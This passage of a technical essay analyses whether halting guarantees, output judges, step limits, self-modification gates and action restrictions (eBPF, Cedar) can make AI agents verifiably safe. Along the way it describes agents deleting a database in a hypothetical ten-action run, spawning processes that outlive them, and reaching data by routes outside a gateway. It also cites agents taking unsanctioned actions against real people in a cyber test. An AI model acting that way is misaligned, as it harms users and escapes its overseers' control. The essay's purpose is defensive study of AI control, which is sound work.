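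Melo and colleagues want to keep the number of possibilities near 2^80, where a check would be feasible, and far below 2^1,000,000, the number of configurations of a one-megabit memory. At a billion checks per second, 2^80 cases would take one computer 38 million years, or a million computers 38 years. An 80-bit input also holds only two and a half of the 32-bit numbers in the aircraft networks.

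Halting still helps with some rules. Pérez-Acle studies three: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret bit, and it must eventually answer every request. He checks the first rule on one fixed input and the second on both values of the secret bit. The last column of the table shows how his rules apply to programs in a total language.

| Rule | In a general-purpose language | In a total language |
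|---|---|---|
| Never performs the forbidden operation on one fixed input | An algorithm can confirm violations but not compliance | One run decides it |
| Publishes the same report for both values of the secret | An algorithm can confirm neither | Two runs decide it |
| Eventually answers every request | An algorithm can confirm neither | Always true |
| Never performs the forbidden operation on any input | An algorithm can confirm violations but not compliance | No improvement |

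The third rule sets no standard for the quality of the answers, which is why a total language satisfies it automatically.

### Releasing only approved outputs

Instead of checking a model in advance, Melo and colleagues propose to check each output before releasing it:

```
guarded x = let y = model x in
            if judge x y then y else fallback x
```

Here `fallback x` is an output that the judge approves for input x, such as a polite refusal. `guarded` provably releases only approved outputs, because it returns either y, if the judge approved it, or the fallback, which the judge also approves. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the model can be a neural network that nobody understands. This method runs the judge once per answer, while checking in advance takes 2^L runs.

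They assume that the judge approves at least one output for every input. A program can therefore find a fallback by trying all possible outputs in turn until the judge approves one. In practice, a designer would choose a standard reply instead.

The filter is proposed for models that are guaranteed to halt. But if a model runs forever, `guarded` releases nothing, so it still never releases an unapproved output.

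| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model may run forever | No guarantee | Any answer passes the judge |
| Model always stops | There is an answer | There is an answer, and it passes the judge |

In the terms used for ordinary programs, the filter provides partial correctness, and halting turns it into total correctness. The model does not need to halt by nature, because the system can put a step limit on any model and return the fallback if the model reaches the limit. Either a total language or a step limit can therefore provide the bottom row.

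The guarantee now depends entirely on the judge. The judge has to halt, or the system will hang after the model has finished. A step limit solves this if the system treats a missing verdict as a rejection. The judge also has to be right, which a step limit cannot ensure. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

The paper compares the filter with Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's trained models that detect and block harmful outputs, and argues that learned safeguards lack the provable guarantees of its own design. The difference is smaller than the paper suggests. If a trained classifier serves as the judge in `guarded`, the proof still holds, and it shows that the classifier accepted every released output. Whether the classifier accepts harmful outputs must still be tested. A handwritten judge would avoid this only if someone could state precisely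 what counts as harmful, and the paper assumes that problem is solved.

A judge can also be too lenient. If it approves the same refusal for every question, a system that always refuses passes every time. The paper acknowledges that fallbacks may reduce accuracy, and the judge it defines requires usefulness only if the designer counts unhelpful answers as unacceptable.

### When the output is a program

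The judge's task is hardest when the model writes code, because whether code is acceptable depends on what it does when it runs. By Rice's theorem, no judge that always finishes can answer such a question correctly for every program. Franco and Gershenson start from a dangerous program, known or unknown, and count every program that computes the same function as dangerous too. No filter can recognise all such programs. Requiring the model to write in a total language does not fix this, since no algorithm can decide, for every pair of total programs, whether they compute the same function.

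Pérez-Acle gives an example that doesn't rely on a contrived machine. A program searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. He also proves that any reliable set of rules n bits long fails to approve some harmless program about n bits long.

In his account, the practical solution is to let the gatekeeper reject harmless programs that nobody is entitled to run. The gatekeeper then doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. For example, it could admit only programs that come with a proof that they never open the safe. His simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

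### Stopping by counter or by incentive

Developers limit the length of a language model's text because nothing guarantees that the model will ever produce the special token that ends it. Melo and colleagues point out that this limit covers only the inner loop, which writes a single text. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which may never end even though each call does. They also mention a technique that lengthens a model's reasoning by replacing the token that would end it with the word "Wait".

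The proposed remedy is a global step counter, or a mechanism inside the model, that forces the system into a final state after a certain number of steps. The system may have several final states and move among them forever, but no input can make it leave the group. The suggested number of final states is about 2^5, or 32, which is few enough for specialists to examine each one.

A counter that limits an AI system's running time has to cover every program the system starts. Franco and Gershenson show why with a simple agent. It asks a computer to run program *a* on input *x*, and when the result arrives, it asks the computer to run a dangerous program. Then it stops. The agent's own decisions take almost no time, but it runs the dangerous program exactly when *a* halts on *x*, so no algorithm can decide for every *a* and *x* whether the agent is safe. If the designers limit both the running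 time and the size of the agent's context and values, safety becomes decidable.

Melo and colleagues also propose giving the system a reason to stop. The utility of being in state s at time t would be

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is a reward and C(t) is a cost that rises with time. They require that C always increases and that, after some time, it exceeds every possible reward. They say that a system with this utility is guaranteed to halt.

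The two conditions do not guarantee that the system halts. Suppose the system collects its utility when it stops, and that stopping at step t earns a reward of 10 − 8/t at a cost of 12 − 1/t. The cost always rises and is at least 11, while the reward stays below 10, so both conditions hold. But the utility is −9 at step 1, −5.5 at step 2 and −3.75 at step 4, and keeps rising towards −2. The system always gains by continuing for one more step, so it never stops. Melo and colleagues left the same gap in their 2024 preprint, where they required only that the penalty exceed the highest possible reward.

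To close the gap, each further step must cost more than any reward the system could still gain. The exponential cost suggested as a practical choice, C(t) = α·e^(βt), achieves this if rewards stay within a fixed range. With rewards between 0 and 10, α = 1 and β = 0.1, every step from the 46th onwards costs more than 10, so a perfect maximiser stops by then.

Even the repaired version works only if the system maximises U. According to the proposal itself, a trained model may pursue an objective other than the one its designers specified, and inner alignment is the problem of preventing this. An incentive to halt therefore requires inner alignment to be solved already, although halting was supposed to make that problem easier. An external counter stops the system whatever its objective is.

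### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can check a fixed finite system by exhaustive search. But he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human-like abilities, needs a guarantee for every finite configuration in which it might run. He argues that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 makes such a guarantee impossible.

A finite structure is a finite set of objects with a list of the relations between them, such as the employees of a company and who is senior to whom. Sentences about these relations may use "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". Some of them are true in every finite structure. For example, if nobody is senior to themselves, and anyone senior to your seniors is senior to you, then somebody has no seniors. This could be false in a company with infinitely many employees. Trakhtenbrot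 proved that no algorithm can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

The proof turns a run of a Turing machine M into a finite structure:

1. The objects serve as moments in time and as cells of the machine's tape. The relations record the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol in each cell at each moment.
2. A sentence F requires that the record begin with the starting configuration, that each moment follow from the previous one by M's rules, and that M be in its halting state at some moment.
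3. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which F is true. If M runs forever, no finite structure makes F true.

So "not F" is true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could confirm every sentence true in all finite structures could also confirm every case of a program running forever, and no algorithm can do that.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is consistent with what Melo and colleagues claim about a model with fixed code, fixed hardware and inputs of fixed length, because such a system is a single finite structure. It also allows guarantees across many configurations. For example, the proof that `insertionSort` is correct covers lists of every length. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all sentences, but an engineer needs to prove only one sentence about one system. CSER made the same distinction between arbitrary and particular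 programs. Capping the size of the structures also removes the obstacle, because only finitely many structures have at most a given number of objects.

### Hardness for one machine

Gumbau Mezquita also objects that checking even a single finite structure can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in that class, and most computer scientists believe that they have no polynomial-time algorithms, though nobody has proved it.

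Hardness in this sense describes how the computation required grows over infinitely many problems, so it cannot apply to one structure and one specification. In his example of chess, deciding who can force a win on an n by n board is PSPACE-complete if the rules suitably limit the number of moves, but that result does not determine how hard the ordinary 8 by 8 game is. The ordinary game may still be infeasible to solve, since by his figure it has about 10^44 positions. He also says that if PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then no sub-exponential procedure exists for the worst cases. That does not follow, because there are running times between polynomial and exponential.

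Franco and Gershenson prove a related result for agents with bounded context, values and running time. Deciding whether such an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete, even given the agent's full description. As with Manino's formulas for neural networks, any correct method is therefore expected to be slow on some cases, but the result does not show which ones.

Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from his results: no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all systems of this kind. This fairly describes the worst case, and engineers usually respond by giving up completeness. Proof-carrying code, one of the strategies he lists, does this. The system must attach a proof of safety to whatever it tries to run, and a fast checker rejects anything without one, including some harmless actions.

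### Systems that modify themselves

The objection is stronger for systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita represents one step of self-modification as a computable function Φ, which takes a program's text, always finishes and returns the text of the next version. Let P be the desired property. He makes three assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.
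- The program that never returns anything lacks P, and so does its next version.
- Some program has P, but its next version lacks it.

He proves that no algorithm can then decide for every program whether its next version keeps its status, meaning that both versions have P or both lack it. He does this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of keeping its status. The first assumption makes this property semantic, and the other two ensure that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

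The second assumption excludes the most natural safety properties, such as "returns no harmful output", because the silent program has them. This is easy to fix, since Rice's theorem requires only that one program has the property and another lacks it.

Ordinary training violates the first assumption, so the theorem does not cover it. The small networks ReLU(x) and ½ × ReLU(2x) compute the same function, but one training step changes their weights differently, and afterwards they generally compute different functions.

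More importantly, Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever, and the proposal Gumbau Mezquita criticizes excludes them. To show that his assumptions can all hold together, he takes P to be "stops on every input" and lets Φ turn each program into one that can stop only on input 0. A total language's compiler would reject the modified programs, so P always persists if every version must pass the compiler.

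If all versions halt and their inputs are bounded, an engineer can also check the next version before it runs, although Gumbau Mezquita claims that nobody can. Because Φ always finishes, the engineer can compute the next version's text and test it while the current version is still running. If the change depends on data that have not yet arrived, the engineer has to wait for the new text and keep the new version from running until the check finishes. This may be slow, and Gumbau Mezquita is right that a system that does not wait will run unchecked in the meantime.

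What nobody can decide in general is whether all future versions will be acceptable. A simpler example than his shows this. Let M be any machine, and define

```
version t = if halted (run t start) then 1 else 0
```

Each version takes no input and returns one number, so anyone can check it by running it. Let the successor of `version t` be `version (t + 1)`, and suppose that 1 is the harmful output. All versions are harmless exactly when M never halts. Whether all versions are harmless is therefore undecidable, even for a sequence of tiny programs that all halt. This supports his conclusion about persistence without his assumptions.

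Limiting the number of modifications removes the difficulty in principle, since a system that may change itself 1,000 times needs at most 1,000 checks. A gate that blocks any version that has not passed a check removes the difficulty without limiting the number of modifications. It works like the output filter, but checks programs instead of answers. Both the limit and the gate must be outside the code that the system can rewrite, or the next version may lack them.

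Gumbau Mezquita doubts that any gate could be adequate. He argues that a verifier that finishes can inspect behaviour on only finitely many inputs, so a system can always misbehave on the others. That is true of testing, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the one for `insertionSort` does. He also argues that a supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be a self-modifying AGI, which needs its own supervisor, leading to an endless regress. A gate that only checks proofs can be a small program that never changes. It doesn't have to analyse the system, because it rejects anything without a valid proof. The regress begins if the system may also replace the gate, since the gate then has to approve its own successor and faces the obstacle that follows from Löb's theorem.

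## Systems that act before they stop

An output filter treats an AI system as a function that receives an input, computes, and changes nothing outside the computer until it returns its output. A chatbot that writes a single reply roughly fits this description. An agent doesn't, because it repeatedly acts and reads the results, and each action takes effect before any final output exists.

A better model is a function that takes the agent's history (everything it has observed and done so far) and outputs its next action. After each action, the environment returns a new observation, which may depend on the action, and the function runs again on the longer history. A total language guarantees that the function finishes each time it runs, and a step counter limits how many times it runs, but neither restricts which actions the agent chooses.

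### Ten actions

Suppose a company asks an agent to free disk space on a server and allows it at most ten actions.

| Action | What the agent does | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folders on the disk | intact |
| 2 | Measures the size of each folder | intact |
| 3 | Deletes the largest folder, which holds the database | gone |
| 4 | Measures the free space | gone |
| 5 to 9 | Deletes five old log files | gone |
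| 10 | Reports that it has freed 400 gigabytes | gone |

The agent stays within its limit and its final report is true, so a filter that examines the report should accept it. Even if the filter rejected the report, the user would see a refusal and the database would still be gone.

Lowering the limit is a poor remedy. A limit of two actions would have saved the database here, but the agent would have freed no space, and a different agent might have deleted the database as its first action. If an agent can choose from 100 commands at each step, and one of them deletes the database, there are 100^10 possible runs of ten actions. All of them stop on time, and about 9.6% include the deletion.

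To prevent the deletion, a check has to come before the third action. The judge therefore belongs inside the loop:

```
next history = let a = model history in
               if judge history a then a else doNothing
```

The judge needs the history as well as the proposed action, because an action that is harmless on its own can complete a harmful sequence. An agent may have good reasons to read a file of passwords and to send an email, but an email sent after reading the file may contain the passwords. The judge also has to decide before the consequences are known. Deleting a folder may do harm only if there is no backup, and someone has to check that first.

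In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ended every run of a cyber test within an hour of a security alert. By then, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If a computer cuts off a function that only calculates, the user loses just the answer. Suppose instead that an agent is compressing a company's database on a disk with no room for two copies. It holds the compressed copy in memory, deletes the original as its tenth action, and would write the compressed copy to disk as its eleventh. If the agent is limited to ten actions, the company loses its database.

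### Programs meant to run forever

Some systems should run indefinitely. Turner raised this problem with his own proposal, asking, "If all programs terminate, how do we write an operating system?" His answer was to separate data, such as lists, which are always finite, from codata, which may be infinite. The usual example of codata is a stream, an endless sequence of values. A program that produces codata doesn't have to finish, but it must be productive. *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages* (Danielsson, 2010) explains this as requiring that a computer can always work out the next unit of information in finite time.

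This program produces all the natural numbers from n upwards:

```
from n = n :: from (n + 1)
```

The check on ordinary recursion would reject it, because n + 1 is not smaller than n. The check on codata accepts it, because `n ::` stands in front of the recursive call, so the first element is available before the computer evaluates that call. Danielsson contrasts this with a definition that is not productive:

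```
bad = tail (0 :: bad)
```

Here `tail` drops the first element of a stream. To compute the first element of `bad`, the computer drops the 0 and must then compute the first element of `bad` again.

Like the termination check, the codata check examines only the program's text, and it rejects some productive programs. For example, the natural numbers can be defined as 0 followed by the same stream with 1 added to every element. This definition is productive, but Agda rejects it because the recursive call is inside the function that adds 1. Danielsson gives a method for rewriting many such programs to pass the check, but the programmer has to do the rewriting by hand.

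Other programs fail the check because proving them productive is a mathematical problem, sometimes an unsolved one. Suppose a function reads a stream and keeps only the elements that pass a test. If it reads 1, 2, 3 and so on and keeps the odd perfect numbers, nobody knows whether it will ever output anything. If it keeps every prime n for which n + 2 is also prime, it is productive exactly when the twin prime conjecture is true. Turner found that even rewriting the sieve of Eratosthenes, the classic method for finding primes, required building in a limit on the gap between consecutive primes.

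### A server that never finishes

A web server, as Manning's *Streams and processes* describes it, processes a potentially infinite stream of requests and produces a stream of responses. Here is a small server for a cash account. Each request is an amount of money, and each response is the amount that the server pays out:

```
serve balance (n :: rest) =
    if n <= balance then n :: serve (balance - n) rest
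                    else 0 :: serve balance rest
```

If the balance starts at 100 and the requests are 30, 80, 50 and 20, the server pays 30, 0, 50 and 20. It never finishes, but it answers each request after one comparison and at most one subtraction. The compiler accepts the program because both recursive calls come after a response.

We can also prove that the server never pays out more than 100 in total, however long it runs. The proof uses the invariant that the total paid so far plus the balance equals 100. This is true at the start, when the server has paid nothing and the balance is 100. Paying n raises the total paid by n and lowers the balance by n, and refusing a request changes neither. Every step therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds throughout an endless run. Since the balance is a natural number, it is never below 0, so the total paid is never above 100.

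Productivity did not supply this proof. If a programmer mistyped the condition as `n <= 1000`, a request for 900 from a balance of 100 would succeed, and the balance would become 0 because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. The server would keep paying every later request of up to 1,000. It would still be productive, since each response would arrive as promptly as before.

Nor can any algorithm find all such faults, because a server may begin to misbehave only once some machine M has halted.

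Like termination, productivity sets no deadline, so the first customer may still wait longer than the age of the universe.

### Agents as codata

The cash server reads a stream of requests that exists independently of its responses. An agent's next observation may depend on its last action, so it needs a different type. McBride (2007), in *Clearly, Haskell is ill-founded*, a message to a programmers' mailing list, gives a model of conversation that adapts easily:

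```
codata Agent = Act Action (Observation -> Agent)
```

An agent of this type consists of an action and a function that takes the resulting observation and returns the rest of the agent, which again starts with an action. In McBride's version, the participant asks a question and, whatever the answer, always has another. He was explaining why a total language can express an operating system. An operating system is supposed to "remain responsive", he wrote, and programs of this kind do.

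The compiler's guarantee depends on the type the programmer chooses. The *Coinduction* page of Agda's manual defines a type of stream processor that can read only finitely many inputs before it has to produce an output. Danielsson discusses a program called `sink`, which reads inputs forever and does nothing with them. Agda rejects `sink` at this type, but it would accept an agent that deletes a file after every input, because each deletion counts as an output.

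Other types have weaker requirements. *Interaction Trees* (2019) presents a Coq library for programs that interact with their surroundings, and *From C to Interaction Trees* (2018) uses the same structure to specify a networked server. Each action in an interaction tree is an event that carries a function from the environment's response to the rest of the program. The tree can also contain silent steps, which have no visible effect. A program that takes silent steps forever passes Coq's check because each step counts as the next piece of codata, even though the program never responds to anyone waiting for it. Silent steps are useful for describing ordinary software, which may hang, but they mean that proving an interaction tree productive does not prove that the server it describes will respond.

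### Calls that leave the language

A separate program, called a handler, determines what each event in an interaction tree does. The checker can therefore establish a good deal about when a program requests an action but very little about what happens next.

Suppose an agent written in Agda can pass a line of text to the shell, the program that takes users' commands to an operating system. In the agent's type, this is one action, and the observation is whatever the command prints. But the line of text is itself a program in a general-purpose language. If it loops forever, the agent waits forever for the observation. The compiler's guarantee still holds, because the agent chose its action in finite time.

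If an action can run a program, a limit of ten actions allows ten programs of any length. One of them could also start a process that keeps running after the agent has finished. A similar problem arises when an agent can start other agents. If each agent may take ten actions, and every action starts a new agent, the first agent starts ten, those start 100, and the ninth generation has a billion agents. Without a limit on the number of generations, this can continue forever, even though each agent stops after ten actions.

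A time limit on outside calls ends the wait but leaves the agent unsure whether the call succeeded. If the agent asks a bank to make a payment and gets no response within 30 seconds, the bank may or may not have paid, so an agent that tries again may pay twice.

A proof about the agent can cover every reply that an outside program or model might send by treating the reply as an arbitrary observation. For example, if the agent prints only the first 100 characters of any reply, we can prove, without knowing anything about the model, that the agent never prints more than 100 characters at a time. But the proof cannot cover what the outside program does in the meantime, such as changing files, unless the proof includes a description of that program or of the limits the operating system puts on it.

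### Restricting actions instead of recursion

Totality makes endless loops impossible to write, and language designers can do the same for a harmful action. Suppose programs in some language can affect the computer only by reading a file, creating a new file or printing a message. No program in that language can delete or overwrite a database, because none of the three operations removes or changes an existing file. Every step of a run either performs one of these operations or only calculates, so the result holds for runs of any length, including infinite ones.

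Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because it covers only properties that some programs have and others lack, and every program has this one. *Do Expressive Programming Languages Always Have Undefined Behavior?*, a post on John Regehr's blog, makes this argument about undefined behaviour, which occurs when a program does something whose result the language does not define. If designers give every operation a defined result, no program has undefined behaviour, even in a language that allows endless loops. The post adds that this takes a lot of work for realistic languages, particularly if programs can interact freely with other levels of the system.

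The two restrictions are independent:

| | Any action allowed | Only reading, creating files and printing |
|---|---|---|
| Program may run forever | No guarantee about the database | Never deletes the database |
| Program always stops | Stops, perhaps after deleting the database | Never deletes the database, and stops |

Restricting actions works well for AI agents because, like an output filter, it does not depend on understanding the model. A language model produces text, and ordinary software around it turns the text into actions. If that software recognises only the three operations above, a request to delete the database has no effect, regardless of why the model produced it. This only works if the software is correct and the list of allowed operations includes nothing as broad as the shell.

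A short list also has drawbacks. The company's agent could not do its job because it could not delete the old log files. And the list prevents only the harm its designers considered. For example, an agent that can create files may fill the disk until the database stops working.

### Small programs inside the Linux kernel

Linux applies both kinds of restriction on a large scale through eBPF, which lets administrators load small programs into the kernel, for instance to monitor network traffic or control access. Before the kernel runs such a program, a verifier examines its possible execution paths to check, among other things, that it terminates and accesses only the memory it is allowed to.

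These are separate checks, because a program that always stops may still read forbidden memory first.

Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, argue that neither check provides the guarantee it is meant to. The verifier had grown to about 12,000 lines of code and contained errors. The researchers counted at least 40 security-related bugs fixed in 2021 and 2022, 22 in the verifier and 18 in helper functions. Helper functions are ordinary kernel functions that eBPF programs may call and the verifier does not examine. Linux 5.18 had 249 of them, and about a third called 500 or more other kernel functions. Even with a perfect verifier, eBPF programs could still run unchecked code by calling helper functions.

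Helper functions also weaken the guarantee of termination. One helper repeats a piece of code a given number of times, and programs can nest these repetitions. Jia and colleagues wrote a program that passed the verifier and ran it for 800 seconds. They calculated that a version with more nesting could run for millions of years.

In slides presented in 2023, Sahu gives an example in which an outer loop runs 1,000 times and an inner loop prints a message 100,000 times on each pass. Printing all 100 million messages takes about two minutes. At the same speed, a third nested loop of 100,000 passes would extend the run to 139 days, and a fourth to about 38,000 years. All these programs terminate because they use counted loops. But LWN explains that the kernel calls eBPF programs during time-sensitive operations, so one that runs too long could make the whole system hang.

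Jia and colleagues propose replacing the verifier. Programmers would write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a general-purpose language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, and the kernel would use a timer to stop any extension that ran too long. The kernel cannot simply abandon a program halfway, because the program may hold a lock that other parts of the system need. Their design therefore records what the program has acquired and releases it when the timer runs out.

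### What has changed since 2023

The original eBPF allowed no loops and limited the length of programs. Developers have since relaxed these rules, partly because the verifier improved and partly because they found long-running programs useful. The verifier still rejects any program that would require it to process more than a million instructions. According to LWN (2025), Alexei Starovoitov, one of eBPF's main developers, described a million as "just a number that felt big in 2019", and programs now often reach it. The limit applies only to the verifier's work, so a program that passes may still call a helper function that repeats its code many times.

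In April 2025 Raj Sahu sent the kernel's developers a proposal for stopping programs that are already running. He wrote that the verifier ensures termination but total execution time has no bound. The patches modify a running program so that it skips its remaining expensive steps and ends cleanly. A later version was in automated testing that September. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF*, a Virginia Tech thesis, combines a similar mechanism with a tool that estimates a program's running time before an administrator installs it.

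KFlex, which its developers presented at the Linux Plumbers Conference, uses the verifier to check a program's use of kernel functions, where the rules are narrow and well defined. It relies on run-time checks for termination and for the program's own memory. eBPF programs may become longer still. LWN's *Suspending and resuming BPF programs* (2026) describes experimental work by Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi that would let a program pause and continue later.

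eBPF programs are far simpler than AI agents, and specialists have worked on their verifier since 2014. Even so, the proposals since 2023 tend to prove in advance which operations a program may use, and to enforce its running time with a timer.

### Rules for each action

A fixed list of operations cannot express a rule such as "the agent may delete log files but not databases". Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, is designed for rules of this kind. Here are two:

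```
permit (principal == Agent::"cleaner",
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource)
when { resource.kind == "log" };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource)
when { resource.kind == "backup" };
```

The principal makes the request, and the resource is what it wants to act on. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The cleaning agent may therefore delete a log file but not the database, because no rule permits that. The second rule doesn't change any decisions yet, but it would protect the backups if someone later wrote a broader `permit` rule.

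Cedar has no loops or recursion, so every decision finishes. More importantly, the language is simple enough to analyse. Cedar's analysis tools translate rules into logical formulas, and an automatic solver looks for a request that satisfies them. For example, an engineer can check whether a new set of rules allows any request that the old set refused, and the answer covers all possible requests. No algorithm could do this for every pair of programs in a typical total language, but Cedar's rules are too simple to simulate a machine M.

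In December 2025 Amazon introduced a preview of a service that applies Cedar to AI agents. The service's gateway runs outside the agent's code and checks each request to use a tool against the rules before the tool runs. In the ten-action example, this check would come before the third action, where it is needed, rather than after the tenth. The service protects only the tools behind the gateway, so an agent with another route to the database could still delete it.

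The analysis proves facts about the rules, which depend on information from elsewhere. If someone has labelled the database folder as a log, the cleaning agent may delete it. If a resource has no label, evaluating `resource.kind` causes an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. This is cautious for a `permit` rule, but it removes a protection if the rule is a `forbid` rule. Cedar therefore includes a validator that checks the rules against a description of the data and can catch such mistakes before anyone uses the rules.

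Cedar also evaluates each request separately. Rules that allow an agent to read the password file and to send email will allow it to do one after the other, unless the application records what the agent has read and includes that record in the next request.
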